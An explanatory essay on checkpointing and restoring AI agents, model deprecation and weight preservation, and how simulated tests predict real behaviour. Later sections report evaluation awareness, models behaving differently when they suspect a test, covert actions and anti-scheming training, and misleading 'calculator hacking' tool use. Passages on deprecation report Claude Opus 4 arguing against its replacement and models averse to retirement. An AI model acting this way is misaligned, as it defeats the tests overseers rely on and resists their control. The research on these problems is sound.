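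Copies cause much less trouble when each has its own environment. A coding agent can explore several solutions at once if each copy has a separate sandbox with its own files. In reinforcement learning, developers start many copies from one state and score the results. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports making up to 64 copies of a running sandbox, taking between 0.55 and 5.1 milliseconds per copy. Duplicating the sandbox duplicates everything the agent changes inside it, but not things outside it, such as the company's bank account.

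### A cash machine can't take the money back

A checkpoint is a saved state from which a system can restart. Restoring one returns the agent to an earlier state, but it does not reverse anything that has since happened at the bank, the suppliers or the mail server.

Engineers knew this problem long before AI agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the notes it has handed out. It treats such devices as an "outside world" that never rolls back. The output commit problem is to ensure, before a system sends output to that world, that the state from which it sends the output can be recovered whatever fails later.

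A system can meet this standard without recreating its exact past. Elnozahy and colleagues require only that the restored state could have occurred in a run without failures and is consistent with what the system has already sent to the outside world. After a crash, the system can therefore redo an hour of lost private calculation differently, but it can't lose the record of a payment it has made, because the restored state would then be inconsistent with that payment.

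Suppose that the agent has approval to pay €4,800 for invoice 417, and that the harness saves a checkpoint just before the payment.

| Time | Agent's record of invoice 417 | Company's balance at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00, checkpoint | Approved, unpaid | €20,000 |
| 12:01, agent pays | Waiting for the receipt | €15,200 |
| 12:02, server crashes | Lost | €15,200 |
| 12:05, harness restores the checkpoint | Approved, unpaid | €15,200 |
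| 12:06, agent pays | Waiting for the receipt | €10,400 |

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) made one approval lead to two payments in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, even though every saved bit was restored correctly. LangGraph saves a checkpoint only when a step is complete, and in their test one step both sent the payment and checked the receipt. When the receipt failed to arrive, recovery went back to the approval, and the payment was sent again.

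Recording the payment first doesn't help. If the harness marks the invoice as paid and crashes before sending the money, the supplier goes unpaid and the record shows that nothing is owed. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record. On recovery, 90 of the 96 went wrong when the action came first, and 93 went wrong when the record came first. The frameworks had almost no protection against a crash at that point, but these figures don't measure how often such crashes happen, because the researchers timed every interruption deliberately.

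The outside world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. If an employee leaves between the checkpoint and the restore, the restored agent could send that person a confidential file because its list of recipients is out of date. If a checkpoint from Friday contains the instruction "pay everything due today" and the company restores it on Monday, the instruction refers to different invoices. In their test runs, Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 references whose meaning depends on circumstances outside the checkpoint, and the most common was "now". They recommend writing down the actual date, version or name.

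### How to avoid paying twice

One remedy is to save every input before the program processes it. After a crash, the system returns to its last checkpoint and replays the inputs in order, much as Cockshott and Michaelson's second computer replayed the keystroke tape. Elnozahy and colleagues explain that this works only if the system can identify and record every event whose outcome isn't fixed in advance. For an AI agent, these events include the model's replies. The harness can record these replies and reuse them during recovery instead of calling the model again.

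Logging restores the agent to the moment before the crash, which is often much later than the checkpoint. But if the crash came before the bank's receipt arrived, the log will only contain the payment the agent sent, so the restored agent can't determine whether the bank carried it out.

The bank does know. The outside world in Elnozahy and colleagues' model keeps no state and takes no part in recovery, but a real bank keeps a ledger and can help. If the payment request carries a unique key, the bank can recognise a second request with the same key and return the first receipt instead of paying again. Programmers call such an operation idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If $f$ is the effect of the request on the account $b$, then

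$$f(f(b)) = f(b).$$

The restored harness must send the same key that the original would have sent. If the harness generates a random key after the checkpoint, the restored harness will generate a different one, and the bank will treat the request as new. Deriving the key from the invoice number avoids this. The service must also support such keys, and ordinary email mostly doesn't, so a supplier may receive the same message twice.

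The harness can also delay its outputs until it has saved a state that includes them. This works well with keys. For example, the harness saves the complete request, "pay €4,800 for invoice 417, key 417", before sending it. If it crashes before sending, the restored harness sends the request and the bank pays the supplier. If it crashes after sending, the restored harness sends the request again, and the bank recognises the key and doesn't pay a second time.

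After a restart, the harness should finish the saved request before it calls the model again. An ordinary program would repeat the same payment, but a language model may combine two invoices in one transfer, which the bank couldn't recognise as a repeat. Waiting for a save before sending each request also delays the bank's reply, which makes a task with many exchanges slow.

When an unwanted action has already taken effect, the agent can only compensate for it, for example by requesting a refund. To do so, it must know that the action happened. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks a cloud service for a new access key and crashes before recording it. The restored agent asks for another key, and the first stays valid with nobody keeping track of it. Agent libOS reduces this risk by leaving its records of external effects in place when it restores everything else. Some effects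 cannot be reversed even when the agent knows about them, such as a supplier having read an email that a second email asks them to ignore.

### Saving the whole sandbox

The agent's own state is the easier part to save, and recent systems have made good progress on it. Dong and colleagues point out that files and running programs must be restored together. Restoring only the files leaves a running program with data in memory that is no longer on the disk, while restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have changed since it was saved.

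Older methods copy the entire sandbox each time. Dong and colleagues found that only 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the file data changed on average between steps of a coding agent's search, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. In their tests, DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, while the agent was waiting for the model's reply anyway, and an average of 1.86 milliseconds to restore one. A self-hosted version of E2B, a commercial sandbox, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. Restoring by copying the files back and repeating all the agent's earlier actions took 14.2 seconds. On coding tasks where the agent often backtracks, saving and restoring took up 39% to 51% of the total time with the other systems and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

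DeltaBox, which has the fastest snapshot in this comparison, keeps the live connections to the language model outside the snapshot, in a separate program.

Wu and colleagues measured how much the choice of what to save matters. They ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for differences that could change the outcome. LangGraph and CrewAI save the harness's record of the work. Hermes and Cline save the project's files and some or all of the conversation. E2B saves the sandbox's files and memory. The table shows how many of each system's 347 runs had each problem.

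| System | Part of the agent's state missing | Parts from different moments | Outside world has changed | Rerun takes a different course | Outside effect forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |

A restore can combine parts from different moments. For example, an agent might repair a faulty file, test it and note that the tests passed. If a restore brings back the faulty file but keeps the note, the agent may submit the file without testing it again. Cline lets users restore the files and the conversation separately, so they can create this mismatch themselves.

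The full snapshot eliminated the first two problems. It didn't eliminate the others, because a snapshot of the sandbox contains neither the outside world nor the choices the model will make next time. The systems save at different moments, so the table isn't a ranking. The numbers in the last column are low mostly because few of the chosen tasks had lasting effects outside the test computer. An agent that regularly sends mail or money would do much worse in that column.

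A restored agent can act differently than it did in the first run without causing harm, for example by answering a supplier's question in different words. The difference matters when something from the first run depends on what the agent did then, such as an approval for a payment that the agent now makes differently.

### Keeping the weights of a retired model

A company that restores its agent assumes that the model is still available. Developers regularly withdraw old models, and a customer who uses a model through an API has no copy of the weights. The customer may therefore still have the harness, context and memory after losing access to the model.

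In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons. Some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and, more speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It also cites safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and, when it had no other option, did things Anthropic considered misaligned. Anthropic also said it would interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, without promising to act on them.

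Storing weights is cheap, but running a model for the public is expensive, and Anthropic says this cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it offers. Its promise to preserve weights therefore covers the files but not access to them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the promise as going further than anything he had seen from other AI companies, and said the main thing missing was a practical way to keep using the old models.

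Anthropic did more than store Claude Opus 3 when it retired the model on January 5, 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to it and that developers can apply for access. The model had said in its interview that it wished to go on sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter that was to carry weekly essays for at least three months. The company made no such promise for other models. During 2026 it retired at least six more, including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and in November it announced that it would retire Opus 4.5 in January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to retired models fail, though the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

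Some critics object to retirement itself. Fiora Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement, and suspects that newer ones object less because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Starlight wrote the essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, which did not review it before publication. The evidence is hard to interpret because Anthropic trains models to view such situations more positively, so a calmer answer could reflect only that training. Anthropic also warns that a model's answers in these interviews can depend on the context.

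### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it released GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users who had lost a tool their work depended on and others who felt a personal loss. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this could still mean about 100,000 people. According to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese news article from October 2026, petitioners disputed the 0.1% figure, pointing out that free users couldn't select GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept switching other users to GPT-5.

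Developers could still use the model through the API for a time, so some users built their own chat programs around it. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that people used GPT-4o's answers to train a replacement. This is the distillation that Hinton described for analogue devices, so the replacement may differ from GPT-4o in cases the training answers didn't cover.

Connecting to the API didn't satisfy everyone either, partly because "GPT-4o" is the name of several models. OpenAI repeatedly updated the ChatGPT version, and withdrew an April 2025 update within days because it made the model flatter users too much. In *GPT4o*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had built an app with a permanent memory wrote that the fixed versions from 2024 were clearly not the same model as the current one, and asked OpenAI to preserve the current one. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17,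 2026 API Endpoint*, another developer who had tried newer models in programs with persistent characters reported that they refused more requests and used a less varied vocabulary. These are individual reports, not controlled tests, but they are consistent with changing the weights while keeping the same harness and memory.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives February 17, 2026 as the API shutdown date for the version of GPT-4o closest to ChatGPT's, and October 23 for the original version from May 2024. Several models that customers had trained further on their own data were due to be removed the same day, because OpenAI was retiring the models they were built on. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o will leave the API altogether in January 2027, but OpenAI's list did not yet include that date in August.

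According to ITHome, the campaigners have reduced their demands from returning the model, to publishing its weights, to only promising not to delete them. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version. OpenAI had not responded by October.

If OpenAI published the old weights, then with the right tokenizer, template and settings they would give the same probabilities of every answer to every new message as before. They would not contain anything a user had told the model, because those conversations never changed the weights. To continue a particular relationship, a user would also need the old chats, which they may have saved and could put back into the context as far as they fit, and the hidden instructions that ChatGPT added to each conversation, which would have to come from OpenAI.

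### Is the restored one the same one?

Suppose someone has everything needed to restore an agent, and its conversation with a user continues where it stopped. Whether the user is still talking to the same AI depends on what one thinks an AI is.

In the lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) repeated his distinction between immortal digital models and mortal analogue ones. In his view, if every computer running a digital model is destroyed but the weights survive, running them again brings the same being back to life. By this standard, Anthropic's retired models do not die as long as the company keeps its promise to preserve their weights.

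In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers favours a narrower view, which ties a user's conversation partner to the individual conversation. One set of weights serves many people at once, and consecutive replies in one chat may come from different machines, so neither the model nor the hardware corresponds neatly to the partner the user knows. On this view, the company's two agents share a past but became separate on Friday at noon, and saving the weights alone would preserve neither.

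Computer scientist Murray Shanahan suggests treating a chatbot as a character that the model plays. In 2023, he, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks the model to think of an object and then tries to identify it by asking questions. If the user restores the conversation to the point just before the object is revealed and runs it again, the model's output may be a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person would have had one object in mind, but the saved conversation contained no chosen object, only answers that any of several characters could have given.

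Each of these views fits some cases poorly. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how a single prompt in 2024 turned Microsoft's Copilot from a helpful assistant into a tyrant that threatened its users and demanded worship. Hinton's standard counts the assistant and the tyrant as one being. A character can pass to a different model that plays it well in familiar scenes but badly in new ones. The developers who moved their characters off GPT-4o complained of this. In September 2025, ITHome reports, ChatGPT users found that a different model was answering some emotional messages in chats where they had chosen GPT-4o, which OpenAI described as a safety measure. The conversation had continued without a break, but the users didn't accept that they were still talking to the same partner.

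## What does a test in a simulated environment show about an AI in the real one?

The owner of a restored agent will want to know how it will behave, whether or not it counts as the same agent. A company usually tests this by giving the agent invented invoices, a pretend bank and suppliers played by another AI. The score depends on the harness, the environment and the rule for counting success as well as the model, so it can change even if the weights stay identical.

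### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by trying things. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for Astra on the same games: 62.7% with a harness called Standard and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter.

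The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can still use earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
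| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Standard harness leaves out part of the agent's state, so Astra has to rebuild its understanding of a game from its notes.

Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. TNW admits that it was one of many outlets to make the mistake of comparing Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling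 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that Sol's scores tripled when it was allowed to keep its reasoning and condense its conversations.

A change of harness doesn't always matter this much. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 300 tasks on live websites, and it scored 40.0% in one harness and 36.7% in another. The main difference was in cost, which was $1,577 in the first harness and $246 in the second.

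The rule for counting success can matter as much as the harness. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) took finished runs by web agents and changed only how they were judged. One judge accepted a task if the agent had probably completed it, and a stricter one required recorded evidence. The stricter rule could remove most of one agent's lead without changing which agent came first. They also found that more accurate scores can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose two agents really succeed on 50% and 40% of tasks, and a lenient judge gives them 60% and 50%. Both scores are ten points too high, so the gap between them is still correct. A more accurate judge that gives them 50% and 45% shrinks the gap to five points.

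### What each kind of test holds fixed

Tests of AI systems differ in how much of the environment can react to what the system does.

| Test | What is fixed | Feedback lost | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Everything the model reads | All of it, since no answer changes the next question | Mistakes can't build up, and the model gets no chance to correct them |
| Replayed conversations | Everything up to the last user message | The user's reaction to the new reply, and the new model's effect on earlier messages | Failures that develop over several turns don't appear |
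| Simulated users and sites | The simulator's rules | Any reaction the simulator doesn't produce | The score reflects the simulator's habits |
| Live trials | Only the model and its harness | None | Samples are small and hard to repeat, and mistakes do real damage |

Tests further down the table include more feedback but give the tester less control. A tester can repeat an exam of fixed questions exactly, within minutes, but can't repeat a week with real suppliers. If the agent pays the wrong supplier during that week, the money is gone.

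### Forecasts from old conversations

OpenAI has studied how well a replay test predicts what a model will do after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for misbehaviour. They used the share of flagged replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

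The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they committed to forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. They compared the replay method with a set of fixed prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, a rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the fixed prompts in seven, which is about what chance would give.

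Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, and a forecast can achieve a high correlation just by reflecting this. A harder test is to compare the forecasts with the assumption that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and Williams and colleagues found no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66). The rates of 11 kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replay was closer for eight of these, but nobody knows before a release which kinds will change that much.

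The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. Because the model and the source of the conversations were unchanged, any difference from its real record had to come from the test set-up. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault, which they have since corrected, was generating the replies with different software from the public service. The same problem arises when different companies offer a model under one name.

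The lack of user reactions seems to have mattered less. In early experiments, simulating several more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That may not be true of agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in a task, with each result depending on what they did before. A tester can't run an unreleased agent on live systems to get those results, because it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

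For coding agents inside OpenAI, the researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools' replies. This simulator could use the original run, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool replies and read-only network services. Another model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and judged which was real. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might do better.

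Researchers outside the company can use the method with public conversations, though less accurately. Forecasts made by replaying chats from WildChat, a collection made in 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private chats.

Replay also provides little information about very rare events. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 74% chance of not appearing in a sample of 300,000. OpenAI still recommends purpose-built tests for rare but severe risks.

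### Customers who are too polite

When a test needs a conversation partner who reacts, developers usually have a language model play the part. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an AI agent works for a shop or an airline and a simulated customer asks it to change an order or book a flight. A program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer with real people.

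*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones.

Differences in the transcripts may explain this. GPT-4o, as a simulated customer, wrote short messages 1.0% of the time, compared with 29.0% for people, and was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Simulators also tended to give a name, email address and order number at once, while a person might only say that they needed help with a return, so the agent had less to find out from simulators. When something went wrong, simulators tried another approach more often than people did and blamed the agent less often.

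More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the models' poor role-playing. When the researchers described real customers' habits in the simulator's prompt, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

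Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. In a separate run of all 115 shop tasks, they kept the same agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference a reader could easily attribute to a better agent.

The researchers chose the 18 tasks by running each candidate five times with a simulated customer and picking three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. The gap between 0% and 30.8% probably overstates the difference between simulated and human customers. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will fail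 all five runs about 33% of the time, so the agent probably failed some of the 0% tasks by chance and would have done better on them in any second round, even with the simulator.

An average can also hide errors that cancel. The simulated success rate over the 18 tasks was 50% by design, which looks close to the 45.2% rate with Americans. But the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 members. A developer who used only the simulator would not have known that the agent served some customers much worse than others.

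Testing with simulated customers can also lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the ones with people. In the conversations with people, the customer had usually misunderstood something or left something out. An agent that people will use needs to cope with such customers, but it gets little practice from a simulator that follows its instructions precisely.

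Some τ-bench scores would not be meaningful even if the simulated customer behaved exactly like a human. Participants in a study by Zhou and colleagues judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations to be successes, and 33% of the officially successful ones to be failures or only partly successful. The participants were also imperfect substitutes for real customers, because they were paid to play the role and had no real flights at stake.

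### Stored websites and live ones

Testers of agents that use websites face the same choice between control and realism. They can build imitation sites, save copies of real ones or send the agent onto the live web. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that imitation sites offer a narrow range of designs, and that saved copies severely restrict where an agent can go. A saved copy is a recording, so it can't show a page that nobody visited while making it.

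Agents often do better in simulated environments than in real ones. *WebChoreArena* (2025) compares agents' scores on tedious chores on simulated websites with their scores on 70 chores on real ones. GPT-5 scored 48.3% on the simulated sites and 31.4% on the real ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% and 24.3%. GPT-4o did badly on both, with 3.4% and 5.7%. The real chores were different tasks, so they may have been harder.

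*AdvSim2Real* (2026) avoids that problem by using the same 150 tasks in a real browser and in a simulator trained to imitate websites. Depending on the version of the agent, between 35.6% and 51.8% of attempts succeeded only in the simulator, and between 0.9% and 2.4% only in the browser. The simulator was clearly easier to succeed in, but the two set-ups also differed in how they processed the agent's commands, displayed pages and graded results, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

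Testers can add some of the problems that simulated environments leave out. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) added ordinary network and website failures to three existing tests, and success rates dropped significantly. *WebForge* (2026) describes generated sites with pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. Both methods cover only the kinds of problems their designers thought of.

An agent's performance is hard to measure reliably on the live web. *TimeWarp* (2026) lists three difficulties: content changes, so a right answer may become wrong; nobody can repeat a test exactly; and many sites try to block automated visitors. Two live tests can also give different results. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live sites, with people judging the results. The agents did far worse than on WebVoyager, an earlier test that also used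 live sites.

### When an imperfect simulator is good enough

Many of these errors don't matter to someone who only wants to know which of two models is better. If a simulator's politeness adds 15 points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same. Developers compare hundreds of versions of a model and can't hire 451 people each time, so they have a strong reason to use simulators this way.

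*WebChoreArena* gives them weak support. Its three models ranked in the same order on simulated and real sites, but on the real sites GPT-5 completed 22 of 70 chores and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 17, a difference that could be due to chance.

Robotics has better data, because engineers have run many of the same tasks in simulation and on hardware. For picking up objects, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated scores and the results of 752 real trials, or 0.98 between the robots' rankings. *X2Real* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 for success rates and 0.84 for partial progress. The *X2Real* figures compare one control program's results across tasks, so they show that the simulator can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, but not whether it can distinguish good programs from bad ones.

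By contrast, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58 for nine models. The simulator was least reliable on tasks that required precise alignment or complicated contact between objects. A gripper that is a millimetre off can still pick up a cup, but it may miss a narrow slot.

So testers have to establish whether a simulator ranks models well separately for each kind of task. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) advises checking a simulator with paired real and simulated runs instead of trusting it because it looks realistic.

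Paired runs can also correct the simulator. Suppose a tester runs $n$ real trials with average result $\bar y$, simulates the same $n$ trials with average $\bar x$, and then runs a huge number of further simulations with average $\bar X$. An improved estimate of real performance is

$$\hat\mu = \bar y + \beta(\bar X - \bar x).$$

Here $\beta$ determines how much weight the simulator gets. If real and simulated results of the same trial have correlation $\rho$, the best choice of $\beta$ multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1-\rho^2$. Using the simulator with 50 real trials therefore gives an estimate as precise as 263 real trials alone would give when $\rho = 0.9$, but only as precise as 55 when $\rho = 0.3$. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that SureSim, a method based on the same idea, gained nothing from extra simulated runs when the correlation was low.

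### Models that recognise a test

The comparisons so far assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it, but a language model may not. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model can have this ability without using it unprompted or changing its behavior based on what it concludes.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. During an experimental OpenAI training run aimed only at greater capability, the share of test cases in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Training two other models not to scheme also raised this share, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers found that inserting sentences such as "This might be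 an alignment test" into the models' reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the models took covert actions.

A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so newer studies ask models directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

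Such measurements have flaws too. Every model that Li and colleagues compared rated real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more lifelike than real transcripts written by other models, so their results partly reflect writing style. Having another model rewrite the last few messages didn't remove the effect. A direct question also shows what a model can do when asked, but not what it detects unprompted, and nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

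Williams and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. The model recognized 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional, hand-written tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labeled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.12% and 5.38%).

A simulated test, like a minimal world model, relies on the agent being unable to tell the substitute from the real environment. If a model regularly recognises tests, the tester learns how it behaves in the simulation but needs some further reason to think that it behaves the same way in the real environment.

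Suppose a model deletes files without permission in 1% of the tasks it thinks are real, and never does so when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate is 0.01%. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, the real rate is 0.95%, which is 95 times higher. A test can also overstate bad behaviour because, as Li and colleagues note, a model may behave worse in a test when it realises that its actions have no consequences.

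Making a test more realistic can't always hide that it is a test. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is a test, and that a tenth of the tests offer the model a chance to blackmail its boss, which happens in one real conversation in ten million. A model given these figures that meets such a chance should put the odds of a test at about 100 to 1, even if every detail is convincing, because the situation is so much rarer in real conversations. Replayed conversations avoid this problem only because they contain common situations in their usual proportions.

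### What a test supports

A good test supports a claim about a stated range of environments. Suppose the company's agent works through 1,000 independent simulated weeks and never pays an invoice twice. The company can then be 95% confident that the agent would make a double payment in fewer than about 0.3% of weeks, for this model in this harness, with suppliers and a bank like the simulated ones. If the simulated bank always answered at once, the test didn't cover what the agent does while waiting for a receipt that doesn't arrive. Similarly, ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

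Testing the agent in varied environments supports a broader claim about it. The company can make the bank slow, have several different models play the suppliers, and make some of their emails angry or write them in dialect. If the agent still never pays twice, its success doesn't depend on the quirks of one simulator. But simulators can share a fault, as with the polite customers. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every area. The company also has to check that the simulation can't reach anything outside it, because in 2026 some supposedly isolated tests reached real organisations.

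The remaining evidence comes from real use. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts along with rates measured in the same way after release, which would help outsiders judge how far to trust the next forecast. One measurement isn't enough, because in the ChatGPT data the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. Changes in the hidden instructions or in what people asked may explain some of this. Either way, a test result can go out of date even if the weights stay the same.
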